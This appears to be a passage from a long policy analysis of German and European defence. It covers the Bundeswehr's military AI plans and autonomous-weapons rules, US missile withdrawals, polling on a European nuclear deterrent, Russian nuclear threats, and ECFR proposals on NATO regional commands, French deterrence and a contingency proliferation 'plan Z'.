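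The Bundeswehr also intends to spend about €50 million on an AI tool to collect and analyse freely available information from the internet, according to hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026). It wants open software architectures for all future arms orders so that it can add AI to weapons more quickly later, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026).

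That last plan relates to the dependence that worried Loss and his co-authors. Under the BMVg concept, the Bundeswehr should be able to run its AI systems without unwanted outside influence and develop them further with its own data. It should avoid closed, proprietary software where possible. At the ministry's request, the two Bundeswehr universities led a study of how Germany could become more independent in military AI, with recommendations on hardware, software, personnel and AI models (Universitäten der Bundeswehr Hamburg und München, 2026).

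Germany could still buy American systems. The Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones, but General Michael Vetter, who heads the ministry's innovation and cyber department, told Locker and Brink (2026), in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*, that sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency. The ECFR paper takes a similar position. Both positions would be hard to apply if German troops could have a closed American system next year but the open European alternative was ten years away. Loss and his co-authors would buy the American system, while the ministry's wording, "where possible", allows either choice.

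The new documents, including the 2026 concept, do not show that German forces are now good at using AI, and Franke's method had the same weakness. The ministry writes that the Bundeswehr is only beginning to exploit AI's potential. In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) still found considerable gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities on a digital battlefield. They called for a profound change of mindset in both the armed forces and the ministry, and for changes to planning and procurement.

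### The rules on human control

In the Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons of February 2025, Germany made a political commitment to keep appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force. The Bundeswehr (2026) explains on its web page about ethical standards for AI that people will continue to make the important decisions and AI will support them.

The detailed policy allows more than this suggests. BMVg officials distinguish human control from human interaction. They write that a person should take part in choosing and attacking targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon strictly requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

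The two statements are compatible if people can exercise control in advance. A commander might decide where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may act, and leave the rest to the machine. The political scientist Frank Sauer points out in a volume from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that the Bundeswehr already uses autonomy in its Patriot air-defence system and in the weapon systems of its frigates. Franke quotes Sauer's warning that a society which stops troubling its conscience over killing in war risks its most basic values. Yet he thinks the Bundeswehr should keep using autonomy in weapons, under rules that prevent gaps in legal responsibility. He had noted that Germany lacked an official document on the subject comparable to those of its partners.

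Commanders can control a weapon in advance only to the extent that they can predict what it will do. Prediction is easiest in open sea or empty sky, where there is little to confuse with a target. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, where it would have to fight among farms, forests and villages. Given the results of the American radar tests in clutter, a commander there would have much less reason to trust a weapon to choose correctly.

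The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon has the same problem as the British one that Franke criticised. The weapon's main purpose must be to use lethal force against people alone. It must also assess its situation, decide, act and learn from the results without any human influence or control. A drone built to destroy tanks would fall outside the definition even if it chose its own targets and killed the crews. The learning condition is even harder to meet, because the ministry wants to keep machine learning generally separate from the operation of its systems. A German weapon built under this rule would hardly ever count as a lethal autonomous weapon, however little humans were involved in its attacks.

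The law still applies to such a weapon, whatever the definition. Before the Bundeswehr introduces any weapon that uses AI, the ministry must review whether it would be legal to use, as Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. But a German promise to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would cover very little if the ban used this definition.

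## German defence, public opinion and a European nuclear deterrent

While German officials worked out how their forces should use AI, Loss was mostly writing about the more basic problem of how Germany could turn promises and money into forces that would deter Russia. In a speech in February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then-chancellor Olaf Scholz called the change of policy a Zeitenwende, or "turning point", and announced a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces.

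### From the Zeitenwende to the cancelled missiles

On 8 April 2024, an advance party of 21 soldiers left for Vilnius to prepare for a German brigade in Lithuania. ECFR's profile of Loss lists an event about the brigade. The invitation, which Loss may not have written, describes the brigade as a flagship project of the Zeitenwende and the first permanent deployment of a German combat formation this large outside Germany.

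In March 2025, the Bundestag was about to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. Loss argued that freeing up the money was only the first step towards a more effective military. In a later piece on NATO, he wrote that Europeans needed to learn to lead as well as to spend more.

Events in 2026 showed that Germany's defence spending had not yet ended its reliance on American long-range missiles. In July 2024 the United States had agreed to start deploying such missiles to Germany in 2026, including ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles with a range of more than 1,600 kilometres, about the distance from Berlin to Moscow. German defence officials described them as a stopgap until European missiles were ready. Then Friedrich Merz, Scholz's successor, criticised the American and Israeli war on Iran. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon confirmed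 that 5,000 troops would leave Germany within a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then decided not to send the missile unit either, according to the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt*.

ECFR's *Striking reversal*, which Loss's profile lists among his publications, treats the troop cut as punishment for Merz and the loss of the missiles as the greater harm. Merz's remarks can't fully explain the cut, because Hegseth also cancelled the rotation of a 4,700-strong armoured brigade to Poland, the Baltic states and Romania. But the missiles probably matter more than the troops, since Germany has nothing of its own to replace them.

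The article calls for a crash programme in deep-precision strike, meaning accurate conventional missiles or drones that can hit targets far behind the front. Strike drones are too slow and carry too little explosive to destroy large or hardened targets more than about 500 kilometres away. The article therefore proposes that Europeans fit boosters to cruise missiles they already have, such as the German Taurus, and launch them from the ground. The same supply chains could later produce European missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, which are due in the mid-2030s. Turkey and South Korea could supply ballistic missiles. Germany is unlikely to be able to buy Tomahawks soon, because the United States fired at least 1,000 at Iran and will refill its own stocks first.

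The list is sensible, but the new European missiles would arrive after the years that Loss and his co-authors consider most dangerous. Much therefore depends on the boosted missiles, for which the article gives neither a date nor a cost.

### Nuclear sharing

Nuclear sharing is the NATO arrangement under which allies' aircraft can deliver US nuclear bombs stationed in Europe. Germany takes part with jets from Büchel, an air base in the west of the country. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime. The arrangement gives Germany a role in nuclear planning and a share of the risk, but no deterrent of its own, because German crews could use the bombs only if the US president released them.

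*Making defence European again*, the ECFR paper of June 2026, mentions nuclear sharing only in passing. Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin count newer aircraft, modernised bombs and Britain's 2025 decision to rejoin the arrangement as progress, but they don't discuss Germany's part. This is surprising in a paper about doing without the United States, because sharing is the main way Germany already contributes to nuclear deterrence, and it would end if the Americans took their bombs home.

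The German government wants to keep nuclear sharing. In February 2026 Merz confirmed that he was talking to France about nuclear deterrence. According to Gibadło and Gotkowska (2026), in *Germany and nuclear deterrence*, any arrangement with France should complement nuclear sharing, respect Germany's legal obligations and avoid creating zones of unequal security within Europe.

### What Europeans told the pollsters

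In a 2026 commentary, Loss argued that voters' support for strengthening nuclear deterrence through European cooperation should give leaders confidence. He probably drew on ECFR's November 2025 poll of 16,393 people in 13 countries. ECFR's *The European archipelago* (2026) reported that many respondents supported developing a European nuclear deterrent. In France and Britain, which already have nuclear weapons, the pollsters instead asked about expanding the national arsenal. A majority favoured this in France but not in Britain.

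In an ECFR poll published in June 2025, an average of 54 per cent of respondents across 12 countries supported an alternative European deterrent that does not rely on the United States (EU Reporter, 2025). In May 2026 ECFR polled 19,481 adults in 15 countries, including 2,138 Germans between 30 April and 13 May. Loss helped with the questionnaire. Only 11 per cent of respondents saw the United States as an ally, half the share of November 2024. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that Europeans generally favoured an independent nuclear deterrent, and that Danes and Italians had become more supportive of the idea since November.

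Kobzová and Zerka also report that the British had gone from firmly opposing the sharing of their arsenal to being evenly split. But *The European archipelago* describes the November question as one about expanding the arsenal, so a change in wording may explain some of this shift.

In June 2025, 64 per cent of Germans polled by Forsa, a German polling company, backed a European nuclear umbrella independent of Washington, according to Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025). Forsa also found that support for talks with France rose from 54 per cent in March 2025 to 75 per cent in December, according to IP Quarterly's *Franco-German Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Start Now*. In YouGov's *Western Europeans reluctant to develop nuclear arsenals*, however, only 28 to 37 per cent of people in Germany and four other countries without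 nuclear weapons wanted their country to build its own. Even fewer western Europeans, between 19 and 29 per cent, approved of having American nuclear weapons in their country, including in Germany, which already has them.

These results are consistent, since a German may want French protection, oppose a German bomb and dislike the American bombs at Büchel. The questions also leave out difficult choices. Talks with France commit nobody to anything, and a "European deterrent" could mean French jets on German airfields or a jointly owned bomb. People who support the idea may disagree about who should pay for the weapons and who should decide to fire them. When ECFR asked people in its May poll to choose between defence and other public spending, most Germans opposed putting defence first.

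The margin of error for the German sample was about two percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in who answered. It doesn't account for people misunderstanding the question or feeling differently during an actual nuclear crisis. Loss's conclusion is reasonable if it means that German leaders can discuss a European deterrent without much fear of voters, but not if it means that voters have approved a particular one.

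ECFR's Coalition Explorer, which Loss and Franke worked on, is separate from these polls. It surveyed policy professionals, so it isn't evidence of public opinion.

### How Russia uses nuclear threats

Loss made his fullest case for worrying about Russia's nuclear weapons in *The Bear With The Bomb*, a June 2026 policy brief (Loss and Westgaard, 2026). Russia had moved some of its warheads to Belarus the month before, and the two countries had practised using them. These drills and a three-day exercise of other Russian nuclear forces together involved 64,000 personnel and more than 200 missile launchers, according to the brief.

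They argue that these weapons have already deterred Western leaders from doing more for Ukraine, without Russia firing any of them. Since 2014, and especially since 2022, those leaders have hesitated to give Ukraine certain weapons or have limited how it could use them. They have also refused to send troops or to protect Ukraine's skies with their own fighters. Loss and Westgaard think Russia is now ready to fight and win a limited nuclear war in Europe. Its goals would be to split the West and to keep the fighting off its own territory.

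The claim about intimidation is easier to support than the one about limited war. Fear of escalation clearly played a part in keeping NATO troops out of Ukraine. Its role in delaying arms deliveries is less clear, because governments also had small stocks and worried about their own defences, and they eventually sent many of the weapons they had first refused. Exercises and new launchers show that Russia is preparing to use nuclear weapons, as all nuclear states do to some extent, but they don't show that Vladimir Putin believes he could win a limited war.

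Rethinking Security's *The dangerous logic of Europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026) rejects the popular premise that Moscow will recklessly use nuclear threats to extend its aggression to NATO countries. It attributes the frequency of those threats to Russia's circumstances rather than to a uniquely low threshold for nuclear use. This is a fair warning against treating Ukraine as a rehearsal for an attack on NATO. Ukraine had no ally bound to defend it, so Russia's success in keeping Western troops out is weak evidence of how it would treat a country that has one. But Loss's case doesn't require an attack to be likely. He and his co-authors worry that doubts about America's promise to defend its allies might tempt Russia to try a limited attack.

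Other critics object to the remedy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Samuel, in *Europe is too late to play the nuclear game*, wants Europeans to rebuild arms control and dialogue instead of adopting stronger nuclear rhetoric. Europe could do both, as NATO did in 1979 when it decided to deploy new missiles and offered to negotiate about them. But Europeans can start on their own defences before Russia is willing to negotiate.

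Loss and Westgaard want Europeans to fill the gaps in their nuclear capabilities and build a deterrent that can work without American support. If Russia exploded one small nuclear weapon over a battlefield, for example, Britain could at present respond only with submarine-launched missiles. France also has air-launched missiles, but it has few of them and has planned to use them as a single final warning. Britain plans to restore an air-delivered option through nuclear sharing, but with American bombs.

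### Regional commands and strikes approved in advance

*Making defence European again*, an ECFR paper, deals with the gaps that Europeans could close sooner. According to the paper, Europeans have left the management of escalation to the United States. A European general in NATO, interviewed for the paper, explained how the alliance would reinforce the Baltic states if Russia tried to cut the land route to them: "we have Ramstein for that". Ramstein is the American air base in Germany that hosts NATO's air command.

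Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin propose turning each of NATO's three joint force commands into the headquarters of a regional coalition that could fight a large war even if NATO's 32 members failed to agree on a response. The command in Norfolk, Virginia, covers the Atlantic and the far north, the one in Brunssum in the Netherlands covers central Europe, and the one in Naples covers the south-east. In February 2026 the allies agreed that European officers would lead all three. The proposal would also move the northern headquarters to Britain or a Nordic country, and the central one, under German and Polish leadership, to western Poland.

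Governments in each region would sign mutual-defence agreements and pre-delegate to their commander the power to activate certain forces and plans once a war had begun. NATO did this during the Cold War because a dozen governments might have taken too long to agree after a surprise attack. The authors accept that regional commands would duplicate some work and weaken NATO's unity. To limit this, they want Europe's larger armies, especially the French and British, to keep forces in all three regions.

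Germany would find it harder than most countries to let a commander act at once, because its constitutional court requires the Bundestag to approve armed deployments, normally in advance. The paper doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. The Bundestag could approve some plans beforehand, or the existing exception for emergencies could be used, but a German-led command in Poland would need to settle the matter before a crisis.

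The authors would extend pre-delegation to conventional strikes inside Russia. In 2023, NATO's military command regained the ability to plan such strikes. Political leaders could let regional commanders hit some targets, such as troops massing behind the front, as soon as a war began, and keep the decision on more sensitive targets for themselves. If they announced this, Russia would know that an attack would meet a quick response. The authors point out that European governments haven't agreed whether long-range missiles are meant mainly to deter Russia or also to help win battles.

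A missile launched under such an order carries a conventional warhead, so this is very different from the pre-delegated nuclear launch that Loss warned about in 2019. The risks still overlap, because Russia might use the same radar or command post for conventional and nuclear forces and could read an attack on it as the start of a counterforce strike. The plan's safety therefore depends on which targets only leaders can approve, and the authors don't specify them.

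France has a particular interest in that list. If German missiles struck deep inside Russia and Moscow replied with a nuclear threat, Germany would have to turn to Paris or London, which might have had no say in choosing the targets. The authors recommend joint exercises among Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, but these would help only if they covered this case.

In *Europeanising NATO*, Ellison and Tielemans (2026) agree that Europe's main problem is organisation. They argue that Europe has nuclear arsenals and growing conventional forces but no centre for managing its nuclear relationship with Moscow. They are more sceptical of American ideas such as flexible response, the Cold War doctrine of matching force to the scale of an attack, and consider them illogical for smaller governments that mainly need to defend territory. Loss and his co-authors also warn against imitating the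 United States, but their plan to manage escalation step by step draws more on American thinking than they admit.

### France and NATO's nuclear planning

France doesn't take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy. Loss and his co-authors want it to join, at least as an observer. European ministries have few officials who understand nuclear strategy, and a separate French system would add to their workload. A separate system might also leave Russia uncertain about which countries France covered, and so encourage it to test the limits of that protection. Britain has always belonged to the group and keeps control of its own weapons, so France would lose less independence by joining than it fears.

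If France still refuses, the authors propose that the same five powers discuss nuclear policy among themselves and take collective responsibility for Europe's security. They start from Emmanuel Macron's speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, in which he asked whether France's closest partners could face a threat to their survival without it affecting France's vital interests. The authors want the leaders of the five countries to answer no.

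A clear answer would help, but a French president would still have to risk an attack on Paris to defend Vilnius, with a much smaller arsenal than the American one. France's advantage is that it is in Europe and could hardly stay out of a war that Russia was winning there. Loss and his co-authors cite West Berlin, where a few thousand American, British and French troops couldn't have held the city, but their presence meant that any attack on it risked nuclear war. French troops in Romania might have a similar effect, though the Berlin garrisons had the American arsenal behind them.

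The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes French "forward deterrence", Macron's term for his offer, as valuable but dependent on NATO's existing nuclear guarantee. If so, it can't replace the American umbrella. The offer also depends on French voters. ECFR's *Under my parapluie* (2026) warns that France may have a very different president in 2027, which would make British support invaluable. Joining NATO's Nuclear Planning Group might make a French withdrawal more embarrassing, but a new president could still withdraw.

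Some critics oppose any European nuclear umbrella. Giltner (2026), in *Europe’s Nuclear Shortcut Would Be a Strategic Mistake*, accepts that the American commitment is no longer guaranteed, but opposes extending British and French protection because he thinks opposing it helps to prevent nuclear war. He is right that promising to protect more countries creates more ways for France and Britain to enter a nuclear war. The promise might also make a war that could turn nuclear less likely, but nobody has good evidence on how much.

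Practical cooperation has begun anyway. German troops are due to take part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026, Aylin Matlé notes in RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*. She criticises the debate for favouring grand designs over near-term steps and joint responses. This applies only partly to Loss and his co-authors. They propose near-term steps, namely observer status and joint exercises, but never say what the five governments should do on the day after Russia uses a nuclear weapon.

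### Whether Europe needs more nuclear weapons

Loss and his co-authors think Europeans would need at least a decade to acquire the nuclear forces needed to deter Russia without the United States. They want governments to decide now, even though the results would arrive only from the mid-2030s, when the period they consider most dangerous would be over or nearly over. Until then, Europe would have to rely on roughly the French and British weapons that exist today.

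Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, argued in 2025 that these forces can meet the extra demands, though he ties this to the outcome of the war in Ukraine. He expects deterring Russia to become easier if it keeps failing to subdue Ukraine, but he foresees enormous problems for the West if Ukraine loses. If Freedman is right about existing forces, a larger arsenal is less urgent than the authors suggest. If he is wrong, new warheads would come too late to help in the years that worry them most. Either way, their strongest argument is for using existing forces better.

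Brookings' *Reasonable sufficiency should guide Europe’s search for nuclear deterrence* recommends spending the money on conventional forces instead. It calls stronger conventional defences and resilience the best shield against Russia, and proposes arming Ukraine so heavily, as a "steel porcupine", that Russia could not gather enough troops to threaten the Baltic or the Arctic. Loss and his co-authors also want much of this, including close military ties with Ukraine.

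If conventional defence succeeds, a Russian government that is losing the war might use a nuclear weapon to stop its enemy's advance, and conventional missiles alone may not deter that. Conventional forces still matter more at the start of a war, because they would prevent Russia from seizing territory quickly and then daring Europe to take it back. Most plausible wars would begin with such an attempt, so there is a good case for funding conventional forces first.

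The European Nuclear Study Group gives Europe five options: relying more on the United States, giving France and Britain a larger role, creating a shared "Eurodeterrent", building new national arsenals, or concentrating on conventional deterrence. Its chapter on deciding between them is called "Choosing Among Bad Options". Loss and his co-authors combine a larger French and British role with conventional forces, and keep the option of new national arsenals in reserve.

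### Plan Z

The most radical proposal from Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin is a reserve "plan Z", which Germany, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine and others would prepare now. It is meant for a situation in which Russia used a nuclear weapon, Washington responded timidly, and Paris and London hesitated to risk retaliating alone. Other European governments might then want their own bombs. To prepare, these countries would share certain nuclear knowledge and technologies, without breaking the law or nuclear safeguards, so that they could build weapons quickly. Russia would then know that using a nuclear weapon might leave it facing about six more nuclear-armed states in Europe. Loss and his co-authors stress that their other proposals are meant to keep Europe off this path.

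International law leaves little room for the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these countries to make nuclear weapons or to seek or receive help in making them, so exchanging anything specific to a bomb could breach it before anyone built one. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice, but Germany also renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of its reunification, and that treaty has no withdrawal clause. The plan's legality depends almost entirely on what knowledge the countries would share, which the authors don't specify.

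Its timing is a bigger problem, because the coalition would start building weapons only after Russia had used one. Russia would then have every reason to destroy the laboratories and enrichment plants before the weapons were finished. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran since 2025 to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Even a successful programme would at first produce only a few weapons, at sites Russia might know about, and Loss's own 2019 article implies that small arsenals are the easiest to find and destroy.
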